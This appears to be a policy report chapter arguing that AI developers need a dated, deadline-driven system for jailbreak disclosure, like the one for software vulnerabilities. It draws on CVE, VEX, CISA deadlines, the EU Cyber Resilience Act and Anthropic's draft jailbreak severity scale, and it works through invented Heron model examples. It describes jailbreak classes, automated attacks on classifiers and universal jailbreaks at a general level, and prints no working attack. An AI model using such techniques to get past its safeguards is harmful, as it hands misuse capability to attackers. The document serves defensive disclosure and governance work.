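Software flaws are a closer parallel to jailbreaks than flaws in shared cryptographic standards are, because they are far more numerous and usually affect particular versions of particular products. Researchers, suppliers and governments handle software flaws in a series of steps, from private report to repair. Most of these steps have no established counterpart for AI safety claims.

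### Private reports and disclosure deadlines

The process usually starts when a researcher finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and reports it privately to the supplier. Both sides then keep the details secret while the supplier prepares a fix, an arrangement called an embargo. The embargo keeps the details from attackers, but it also leaves customers trusting a product the supplier knows is insecure and gives the supplier little reason to hurry.

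Disclosure deadlines limit how long the details of a reported flaw stay private. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives suppliers 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details even if there is no fix. If the supplier fixes the flaw in time, the team waits 30 days after the fix before publishing so that users can install the update.

Suppliers mostly meet the deadline. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public tracker, lists 57 reports from 2026 that suppliers had closed by 3 November. Half took 42 days or less, and only three took more than 90. The typical wait is longer than 42 days, because 44 other reports were still open and within the deadline. Another six were overdue and unfixed, five of them in Google's own Pixel phones and Android software.

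A supplier's fix protects users only once it reaches their devices. The tracker gives a date for the first protected device in only 11 of the 57 closed cases. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which the maker of a component has fixed it but the companies that build products from it have not yet adopted the fix. A similar gap arises when businesses keep building on an older version of an AI model after the developer has improved the safeguards on a newer one.

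### Names, scores and evidence of exploitation

A publicly known software flaw normally has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Log4Shell, for example, is CVE-2021-44228. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors the CVE programme, calls it "the backbone of cyber defense" because it provides consistent identifiers and descriptions. A customer can use the number to ask every supplier about the same flaw, and a supplier can't avoid the question by denying a slightly different flaw. The programme nearly lost its funding in 2025. In January 2026 its board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes quoted in an article that longform.social (2026) reposted.

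Most CVE entries also have a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a number from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage that could do. The base score does not show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. A similar score for attacks on AI systems could separate those that require an immediate retest of a safety claim from those that can wait for the next scheduled review.

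Until this year, NIST gave every flaw in its National Vulnerability Database its own severity score, even if the submitting organisation had already supplied one. It ended that practice in April because it could not keep up with submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). NIST added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew. It now prioritises the flaws most likely to cause widespread harm, and rechecks a modified entry only if it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis. The submitting organisation is often the supplier of the flawed product, so many entries will now have no independent score. A registry of AI flaws could face the same problem, especially if automated attackers start to file reports.

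CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used. Federal civilian agencies must repair these flaws by a deadline. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued new rules for setting repair deadlines. Executive Gov reports that the rules replaced two earlier directives. The deadline now depends on whether the affected system is open to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether success would give total or only partial control. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, and some low-risk flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. An agency can also change its deadline by reducing the danger, for example by taking a system off the internet. An AI developer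 could likewise get more time for a retest by restricting the capability that a jailbreak exposes.

If a flaw meets all four conditions, the agency has three days to repair it and must check whether someone has already broken in. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, states that agencies must start following the new deadlines by 7 December. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the directive does not address flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. AI developers would often face flaws with no patch.

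FedRAMP's rules require cloud providers to assume that an attacker can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary. AI developers could copy this default. FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that is not following its rules after 7 March 2027.

The EU requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that are being exploited. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A full notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports go to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. ENISA opened the reporting portal on the day the duty began, but the portal does not yet accept voluntary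 reports of other flaws and near misses (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

The reporting duty applies to a vulnerability only if there is "reliable evidence that it has been abused by a malicious actor", according to the definition quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026). UK AISI's February attack on Anthropic's classifiers would not meet that test, because the attackers were researchers working with the company's knowledge. Requiring evidence of abuse is sensible for emergency repairs but too strict for reopening a safety claim, because a laboratory demonstration can refute the claim.

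### VEX, a dated answer from the supplier

A customer who reads about a new flaw must still find out whether it affects the products they own. The Log4Shell flaw was in Log4j, a component that many suppliers had built into their software, sometimes in a form that attackers could not exploit. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) gives suppliers a standard, machine-readable way to tell customers whether a product is affected. Each statement links a product version to a vulnerability and gives one of four statuses. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) sets out what should accompany each status, and the last column of this table adapts the statuses to jailbreaks.

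| Status | What the supplier adds | Possible meaning for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Under investigation | An update at a later date | The developer has a report and is retesting |
| Affected | What customers should do | The jailbreak works on this version |
| Fixed | Which versions contain the fix | It worked on an earlier version but fails on this one |
| Not affected | The reason | The developer has grounds to think it does not work on this version |

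The following statement uses the format of OpenVEX, an open version of the standard. The model, Heron 3.2, and the jailbreak are invented.

```json
{
  "vulnerability": {
    "name": "JB-2026-0042",
    "description": "Universal jailbreak for multi-step hacking tasks"
  },
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "products": [
    {"@id": "pkg:generic/heron@3.2?safeguards=2026-11-20"}
  ],
  "status": "affected",
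  "status_notes": "We retested through the API on 30 November. The jailbreak completed 14 of 20 test tasks. We withdraw our claim of 3 September that we know of no universal jailbreak.",
  "action_statement": "Turn off code execution for unverified users until we release new safeguards.",
  "action_statement_timestamp": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z"
}
```

The product line identifies both the model and the version of its safeguards, which system cards often omit. The notes record how the developer reached its conclusion and which earlier claim it is withdrawing. The date shows which statement is current, since each new one overrides those before it. OpenVEX calls a statement "useless without a timestamp". If Heron's developer had published an "under investigation" statement on 20 November, customers could also see that the retest took 11 days.

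Software can act on these statements automatically. DefectDojo, which companies use to track flaws, hides those that a supplier marks "not affected" or "fixed" and keeps the rest active, including any with a status it does not recognise. A business that builds on Heron could have its software turn off code execution as soon as the status changed to "affected".

The "not affected" status would need the most revision for AI. OpenVEX allows five standard reasons for it. Four apply when the vulnerable code is missing, never runs or is beyond an attacker's control, but a jailbreak seldom depends on an identifiable piece of code. The fifth is that built-in protections completely prevent exploitation by known attacks. OpenVEX warns that this is hard to prove because attackers have often got past such protections, typically with small changes to an existing exploit. Few AI developers could honestly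 give that reason for a classifier, so they would need a more modest one, such as "we tried this attack and variants of it for 80 hours without success".

A statement can also become too broad without anyone noticing. CISA gives the example of a supplier that declares every version of its program unaffected by Log4Shell because the program does not use Java. If the supplier later rewrites the program in Java, the old statement covers the new version and may be false. Similarly, an AI developer that wrote "our models are not affected" would be making a claim about models it had not yet trained.

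VEX could not replace dated safety claims, because a statement covers only the vulnerabilities it names. CISA (2022) cautions that the statements address known risks and that new vulnerabilities may emerge. CISA (2023) also says that, for most suppliers, whether and when to issue a statement is a business decision. A customer who finds no statement therefore cannot tell whether the supplier has tested the product, is still testing it or does not know about the flaw.

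### Why jailbreaks are harder to track

Jailbreaks are hard to count. CVE generally assigns separate numbers to bugs that a supplier could fix separately, and engineers can usually trace each bug to particular code. But an attacker can reword a jailbreak in thousands of ways, and one round of training may stop only half of those versions. 0DIN counted 130 old jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7, but another cataloguer could have grouped the same techniques into 20 jailbreaks or 1,000.

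Jailbreaks are also harder to reproduce. Many software bugs produce the same result every time under the same conditions, but an AI model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts. A developer that tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no successes, and may then reject a valid report. It would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and successes, along with the model version and the date.

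The developer and the researcher may then disagree about whether the output was harmful. With most software bugs, both sides can see the breach, such as an outsider reading a restricted file. Whether a jailbreak's output is harmful depends on the developer's policy and on what else an attacker could use, as in the dispute over the 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1.

Declaring a jailbreak fixed is the least certain step. By the calculation used for Anthropic's January claim, a developer would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the jailbreak's success rate was below 0.1%, and that result would apply only to the wording tested. Software fixes can also be incomplete. Researchers found more flaws in Log4j within weeks of the first, and in CISA's example a supplier told customers to install version 5.1, then had to tell them to install version 5.2. But each of those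 flaws had its own number, so the supplier could say exactly which ones version 5.1 had fixed.

Some jailbreaks may have no fix for a long time. Anthropic recognises this in its draft severity scale, which allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability of the model. CNAS argues that all models are vulnerable in principle, because they learn to tell acceptable requests from forbidden ones through examples, and no set of examples covers every case. For some jailbreaks, "affected, with reduced access" may be the most accurate status for months.

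### What exists for AI flaws

The fullest proposal for AI is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. They want researchers to file standardised flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and would promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. Longpre and colleagues consider this system urgent because jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, whereas a private report normally reaches only one.

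AI companies have adopted bug bounties more readily than any other part of software security's system for reporting vulnerabilities. In July 2026 Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies, where researchers can submit possible hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its scope is narrow, and Anthropic decides whether a submission counts. 0DIN accepts jailbreaks of many companies' models and pays according to their severity and impact. Bounties help developers find weaknesses but don't by themselves require them to update their published claims. Some also restrict what participants can say. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biological jailbreaks of its ChatGPT agent required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings.

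Flaws in the software around a model can already receive CVE numbers. For example, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a weakness in its Copilot assistant that could expose a user's data. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, covers failures of models themselves, and the AI Incident Database collects reports of harm. Neither database can require a developer to respond to an entry with a dated status.

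AI developers lack several parts of the software security system. They have no common numbering system for jailbreaks, so outsiders can't easily tell whether two companies are discussing the same one. They also have no agreed way to rate severity, although Anthropic and CNAS have proposed scales. There is no widely accepted deadline for fixing a jailbreak or correcting the claim it refutes.

CNAS recommends that the US government create a standing process for handling new jailbreaks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test it on other companies' models. One report could then reopen claims about several models, which would remedy a serious weakness of private bounties. With such a process in place during the June dispute over Fable 5, the government could have reproduced the reported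 jailbreak and given both sides a common set of facts.

### When the clock should start

A deadline for reassessing a claim could run from the day the developer learns of an attack or from the day the attack becomes public. Outsiders can verify the publication date more easily. But if the claim remains officially valid until the attack is published, the developer gains by delaying publication. It can prolong an embargo, require bounty hunters to stay silent or threaten researchers with legal action. The public could then be left with a false claim even if the researcher did everything properly.

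Suppose a researcher privately reports a working jailbreak to the developer on 1 March and publishes it on 1 June, and the developer has 30 days to reassess its safety claim. If the 30 days run from publication, customers may rely on a false claim until 1 July. If they run from the private report, the developer has to confirm, narrow or withdraw the claim by 31 March. If the researcher has signed a non-disclosure agreement and never publishes, a deadline counted from publication never arrives.

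Software security offers precedents for starting the clock earlier. Project Zero counts its 90 days from the private report. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the clock starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) notes that the manufacturer can learn of it from any source, including a customer complaint or a media report. AI developers could apply the same rule to attacks that their own staff discover, which might otherwise never become public.

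If the clock starts when a developer becomes aware of a flaw, the developer can avoid the duty by not looking. Addleshaw Goddard points out that the Act does not require manufacturers to search their old products for exploited flaws. An AI company could similarly close its bounty or make reports hard to submit. A backstop date makes this less useful, because the claim lapses anyway unless the company retests it.

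Developers would also receive many vague, mistaken or malicious reports, and they should not have to withdraw a claim because of a rumour. The clock could start when a developer receives any report that identifies the model and gives enough detail to try to reproduce the problem. The developer could then close the report by recording what it tried and how many times. If the two sides disagreed about whether the report was detailed enough, someone outside the company would have to decide. Anthropic raised a similar objection in June, when it complained that it had received only verbal evidence about Fable 5.

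Outsiders can't enforce a deadline if they don't know that a report exists. Project Zero has been testing early public notices since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the supplier and product and publishes the date of the report and the date the 90 days end. It withholds all technical details until the deadline. Willis describes the notice as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He accepts that it may bring suppliers unwelcome attention when only they can fix the flaw. Many developers of hosted AI models would be in that position, but their customers could still use the warning to limit what they let the model do in the meantime.

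A notice about Heron 3.2 could state that somebody had reported a universal jailbreak on 20 November and that the developer's answer was due on 20 December. The researcher or an independent body should publish it, because a developer that wanted to hide the report would also want to hide the notice. Bounty contracts would have to allow this disclosure even if they kept the jailbreak method secret. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI limits delays in publication to 30 business days.

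Government control of disclosure could bring the same problem back. Under CNAS's proposal, the central process would also authorise the publication of jailbreaks, to reduce the security risk. Officials may have good reasons to keep a method secret for months, but if the deadline depended on publication, doing so would also keep the developer's claim in force even though both the government and the developer knew it was false.

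## Which new attacks should force reassessment

If the time allowed for reassessing a claim starts when a developer receives a report of an attack, the developer needs a rule for deciding which reports count, because many jailbreaks posted online have no bearing on what a particular system card claims. A trigger is an event, named in advance, that requires whoever made the claim to reassess it. A well-drafted trigger would cover UK AISI's February attack but not a trick that makes a chatbot swear.

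### Four tests of relevance

A new attack should reopen a claim if it meets four conditions. The kind of attacker assumed in the claim could carry it out. The attack either contradicts the claim outright or belongs to a kind that the original tests did not cover. It works on the model in question, or there is good reason to expect it would. The behavior it unlocks could cause serious harm.

The assumed attacker has a certain kind of access and a certain amount of skill, time and money. If a claim covers people who use a model through its API, an attack that requires retraining the weights doesn't affect it, because those users can't access the weights. Skill is harder to judge. UK AISI's February attack took experts months to develop, but it could still matter to a claim about less skilled people, because the finished attack is cheap to run and they could use it if somebody packaged the code.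 A developer that dismisses an attack as too difficult should therefore record what would change its mind, such as publication of the code.

A dated record lists the methods the testers used and the attack cut-off date, so it is fairly easy to check whether the original tests covered a new attack. For example, participants in the Fable 5 bounties could not automate their attacks through the API, so the bounties provide little evidence about a new attack that is automated this way. An attack of a familiar kind usually adds less information, but it still matters if it directly contradicts the claim. If a developer claims that experts would need several days to find a universal jailbreak, and somebody finds one in an afternoon with an old technique, the claim is wrong even though the original testers had tried that technique.

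An attack's success against one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. Only two of the four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* broke under identical tests. But CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that worked on small models with downloadable weights and then on leading commercial systems. Success against a closely related model, such as an earlier one with the same classifiers, is stronger evidence.

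The developer should reproduce an attack on its own model. Outsiders may lack the money, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. If a developer could ignore an attack until an outsider showed that it worked on the developer's model, the developer could avoid reassessment by banning the people who tried.

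How serious a new attack is depends on the harm the safety claim covers. For example, a trick that reveals Claude's system prompt has no effect on a claim about hacking, since Anthropic does not try to stop people from extracting the prompt and publishes its system prompts itself.

Someone with the attack report and the dated record can usually judge access and coverage within a few days. Reproducing the attack and judging its output take longer. A developer could therefore use access and coverage to decide whether to start a reassessment, and answer the other two questions during it.

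### Attack classes as triggers

A list of named attacks would soon be useless as a trigger for reassessment, though it would be the simplest option. According to CNAS, a prompt known as "Do Anything Now" worked on almost any forbidden request when ChatGPT was new. A developer that had promised to retest only after each new version of that prompt would not have had to respond to UK AISI's attack in 2026. Adding UK AISI's method to the list would help only until the next automated attack, which will have a different name.

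A promise to reassess after any new jailbreak would instead trigger reassessment too often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons from each of 54 models. The estimates are 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have a 95% chance of at least one success against Neon and a 51% chance against Astra. Claims about both models would always be under reassessment, so customers would learn nothing from hearing that a claim was being reassessed.

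Attack classes avoid both problems. An attack class is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness under the same kind of access, so one defence or one failure is relevant to all of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

One way to define the classes is by the access an attacker needs, which may be only a chat window, the ability to send thousands of automated queries, permission to fine-tune the model, or a copy of its weights. Outsiders can usually tell from a published paper which of these an attack requires. However, the classes are broad. A clumsy role-play prompt and an ingenious handwritten jailbreak fall in the same class because both need only a chat window.

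Developers can also group attacks by the safeguard they defeat. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes safeguards that members of this industry body use or are researching, such as classifiers and user monitoring, and the known limits of each. A developer could promise to reassess whenever somebody defeats a type of safeguard that its safety claim relies on. But a person who gets a forbidden answer often can't tell which safeguards failed, so the developer would have to work this out from its own records.

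The most precise way to classify attacks is by the assumption each one breaks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer might list its assumptions when it claims that a model can't do dangerous hacking. The template splits that claim into narrower ones about how harm could occur, which test tasks stand in for real attacks, and how evaluators run those tasks. If somebody shows that a model can fail the test tasks and still carry out the real attacks, every claim that relies on those tasks needs reassessment.

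UK AISI's February attack belongs to a different class under each method. Classified by access, it is an automated attack that needs only the responses an outside user can see. Classified by safeguard, it is an attack on classifiers. Classified by assumption, it is an attack that breaks the assumption that a system is safe from automated attacks if human testers failed to break it. Classifying by assumption leads most directly to the claims that need checking, including those by companies whose classifiers work quite differently from Anthropic's, but it is useful only if the claimant wrote the assumption down. A developer could base its triggers mainly on listed assumptions and add a few access classes to catch attacks that break unlisted ones.

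MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, instead classifies attacks by how they manipulate a model's behaviour. Its taxonomy puts every attack in exactly one class so that different people label the same attack the same way. A trigger for reassessment doesn't need that restriction, because an attack that breaks two assumptions should reopen the claims that depend on either. The taxonomy also covers only single-prompt attacks, so developers would need further classes for attacks that unfold over a long task.

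### Anthropic's severity scale

An attack's class does not show how much harm it could do. In July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to draft the scale, which is modelled on CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. CJS covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking.

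The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each step meant a fourfold increase, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one. Averaging the levels of several jailbreaks would therefore be misleading.

A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

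| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one success takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Output at the level of a hacking expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences | Nothing that existing tools do not already offer |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | Many different ones | A single vulnerability |
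| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | The model does most of the work | The user has to be highly skilled with language models |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It is already public, or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

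Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could produce work that impresses professional hackers but be so awkward to use that few of them could get it to run. Unreliable output reduces the capability gain. If a jailbreak produces 20 possible attacks and only an expert can tell which two will work, the attacker still has to supply much of the expertise.

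The rater adds the four scores to get an initial level. If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. The rater may later raise the initial level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow. It may exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to fix. Or it may become much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed weakness.

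The floor prevents a company from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one. The company can still choose low scores in the first place, and a zero for capability gain is enough to determine the result. One remedy would be to require anyone who gives that zero to name an existing tool that does the same thing, so that an outsider could check the score.

A CJS level is a better guide to how fast a developer should respond than to whether a safety claim is still true. For example, if a researcher finds a universal jailbreak and tells only the developer, the jailbreak gets the lowest possible score for discoverability. That score is reasonable for judging the immediate danger, but the jailbreak still disproves a claim that none exists.

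The scale would also need to change before anyone used it outside hacking. It gives the most weight to jailbreaks that help experts, but many claims about biological weapons concern novices. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a jailbreak that helped only novices could overturn the top claim.

### Why a severity rating needs a date

Anthropic's Log4Shell examples show how much a jailbreak's rating depends on timing. In two of them, somebody jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and uses it to discover the flaw when no other tool could find it. In the third, somebody jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 because it adds nothing to what existing scanners can do. The model does essentially the same thing in all three, and only the available tools have changed.

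A rating such as "CJS-3" is therefore incomplete without the date of the assessment and the tools the rater used for comparison. Two people could correctly give the same jailbreak different levels if they rated it six months apart.

A rating can rise or fall over time. Capability gain tends to shrink as other tools improve, but discoverability jumps if a secret technique leaks. Suppose a developer rates a confidential jailbreak in March. That rating may be too high if a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards in May, or too low if somebody posts the technique online in June. The floor rule should allow both corrections, since it exists to stop raters from overriding a calculation, and rescoring with new facts is a new calculation. Anthropic could make this explicit by requiring a new score after a leak or a major change in the available tools.

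The comparison with existing tools also affects what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic wanted Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find, and was less concerned about the rest. When another company releases a better model, some of the searches Anthropic wanted to block become less of a concern. This makes sense for each company, because blocking help that people can get elsewhere achieves little. It is less reassuring for the industry as a whole, because the company with the weakest safeguards can set the standard of comparison, and a jailbreak of any other model then looks less serious.

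### Hayum's axes and later proposals

About a week before Anthropic's draft, Ben Hayum of CNAS proposed four axes the US government could use to judge a jailbreak. They overlap with Anthropic's but cover all kinds of misuse.

| CNAS axis | Range | Closest axis in Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | From one prompt, to many in one field, to many across several fields | Breadth |
| Depth | From a single question, to a longer conversation, to a long task that the model carries out as an agent | None |
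| Unlocks | From minor or already available help to severe harms that were otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | From one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt | Ease of weaponization and discoverability |

The most useful addition is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only on single questions or also across long tasks. UK AISI jailbroke Fable 5 for single questions within hours and extended the jailbreak to multi-step agentic work within days. A developer that claims its model resists misuse over long tasks needs to know which of these an attacker has achieved. Anthropic covers this only indirectly, by noting that a broader technique is more likely to work at every step of a harmful project.

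Anthropic's draft is clearer than Hayum's diffusion axis about how a technique spreads. A secret method that anyone could use and a published method that only a few experts can use might look similar on Hayum's axis, but they call for different responses because secrecy protects the public only in the first case. Hayum also gives no rule for combining his four axes, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about how serious a jailbreak was. His axes describe an attack well, but setting a deadline based on severity requires something closer to Anthropic's levels.

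0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* also sets out a numerical framework, whose first dimension is "blast radius", or how many models a technique affects. That would help a central body decide which companies to warn, but a developer reassessing its own claim mainly needs to know about its own model. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's axes. A scale from an industry body is more likely to be widely used than one from a single company, but the Forum's members are the companies whose models it would rate.

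### Three hypothetical attacks

Suppose the invented model Heron 3.2 has a successor, Heron 4. Its developer claims that skilled people with ordinary API access would need at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak for hacking tasks. The evidence is 2,000 hours of manual attacks by hired experts.

In the first case, somebody posts a role-play prompt that gets Heron 4 to write an attack on one old, well-known software flaw. Anyone with API access can use the prompt, and the developer finds that it works on 30 of 50 attempts. But the original testers had tried many role-play prompts, and free tools already contain attacks on this flaw, so the prompt is CJS-0. The claim is about universal jailbreaks, so a prompt that works on one task doesn't contradict it.

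The developer should still spend an hour or two trying the prompt on other tasks before closing the report, because the person who posted the prompt may have tested it on only one. If it also works on 12 of 20 unrelated hacking tasks, it isn't narrow, and the developer has to reopen the claim. A narrow prompt can still be dangerous. If this one had revealed an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use, the developer would need to act the same day, even though its claim about universal jailbreaks would still be true.

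In the second case, researchers publish a new automated method that found universal jailbreaks of three other companies' models for about $500 each. The method needs only ordinary API access. The researchers did not test it on Heron 4, so nobody yet knows whether it works on that model. The developer should start a reassessment and mark the claim "under investigation", because its experts' 2,000 hours of manual testing did not cover this method, and readers can no longer infer from those tests that the model would resist it.

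If the developer's staff fail to reproduce the attack on Heron 4, that alone is weak evidence that the model is robust, because they may have used the method badly. They should first run a positive control by repeating the researchers' success on one of the three models in the paper, with permission from the company that made it. If that works and a comparable effort then fails against Heron 4, the failure is good evidence for the claim.

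In the third case, a bounty participant finds a universal jailbreak of Heron 4 after 25 hours and reports it under a non-disclosure agreement. The attacker had the access and skill that the claim assumes, and the jailbreak works on the model itself and unlocks serious help with hacking. The technique is a variant of one that the original testers had tried, but the claim still fails because 25 hours is less than 40. The jailbreak's secrecy lowers its CJS level, which may give the developer more time to repair the safeguards, but it doesn't justify keeping the claim, since another attacker may find the same technique. The developer can withdraw the 40-hour figure without describing the jailbreak.

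Other companies may also need to reassess their claims. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as an example. A company that learns of the Heron jailbreak this way should start its own deadline that day. The researcher may not be free to tell anyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing even resolved ones without consent, but its newer programme for jailbreaks related to hacking lets researchers inform other affected companies.

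### False alarms, missed attacks and who decides

Any trigger will start some unnecessary reassessments and miss some attacks that matter. How sensitive to make it depends on the cost of each mistake. Let C be the cost of checking a report, L the loss from leaving a false claim in place until the next scheduled review, and p the chance that the attack refutes the claim. Checking is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, or

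p > C/L

If checking an attack takes five person-days and missing one that refutes the claim causes a loss equivalent to 200 person-days (both figures are invented), the developer should check any attack with more than a 2.5% chance of refuting the claim.

Suppose the developer receives 100 reports a year, four of which refute a claim. A loose trigger selects 20 reports, including all four, and checking them takes 100 person-days. A strict trigger selects five, including three of the four, and checking them takes 25 person-days. The strict trigger saves 75 person-days but misses an attack that does harm equivalent to 200 person-days. With these figures the loose trigger is better, even though 16 of its 20 alarms are false.

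False alarms waste staff time, and customers who see "under investigation" every week will stop paying attention to it. A hostile competitor could also flood a developer with plausible reports. These are reasons to screen reports for access and coverage before changing a claim's public status, but they don't justify waiting until an attack has succeeded on the developer's own model.

The greater problem is that the developer pays for the check, while customers and the public bear much of the loss from a missed attack. A developer that considers only its own costs will set the bar for reassessment too high. It also has reasons to call a jailbreak minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testers, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. They add that a written record of a risk could later help somebody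 sue the company. Companies' severity rubrics are often secret and differ so much that a top-severity finding at one company "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another.

Their evidence comes partly from their own experience. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted proof that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for repairs. Both have a stake in how severity is rated, since researchers who find jailbreaks gain money and reputation from high ratings, and FAR.AI tests models for developers. Companies have the opposite incentive, so neither side should make the final decision on severity.

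Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want similar scales for other dangerous subjects. They propose that developers publish their rubrics and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and count it in published statistics. They eventually want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company, similar to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, although it still depends on developers being willing to respond.

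An appeal takes time, and few independent experts have both the skill to judge a serious jailbreak and permission to see it. Another way to limit the conflict of interest is to give severity ratings less influence. If severity determines only how quickly the developer must respond, a company that underrates an attack gains a few weeks but still has to reassess the claim. Outsiders can verify whether an attack contradicts a claim, or falls outside the original tests, more easily than they can verify how much it would help a criminal.

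### A specimen trigger clause

In its report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections for its more capable models, Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards' effectiveness may change and promises to monitor whether the report's key points continue to hold. A trigger clause would add named events and deadlines to such a promise. The example clause below is for the invented Heron 4, and its time limits are also invented.

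| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Skilled people with ordinary API access would need at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak of Heron 4 for hacking tasks. |
| Event | We will reassess this claim if we learn, from any source, of an attack that such people could carry out and that meets either condition: (a) it produced a universal jailbreak of Heron 4 in less than 40 hours; or (b) it breaks an assumption in our published record, or uses a method our tests did not cover, and has produced a universal jailbreak of a comparable model. |
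| Deadline | Within five working days of receiving a report, we will decide whether this event has occurred. Within 30 days of receiving it, we will confirm, narrow or withdraw the claim. For an attack at CJS-3 or above, the limit is seven days. If we miss the deadline, the claim lapses. |
| Responsible person | The head of safeguards carries out the reassessment. An outside reviewer, whom the head of safeguards cannot appoint or dismiss, settles disputes about relevance and severity. |
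| Interim status | From our decision that the event has occurred until the reassessment ends, we will mark the claim "under investigation" and advise customers not to begin new uses that depend on it. We will not describe the attack. |
| Record | We will publish the dates of the report and the reassessment, the number of attempts we made, the result of any positive control, and the date and basis of any severity rating. |

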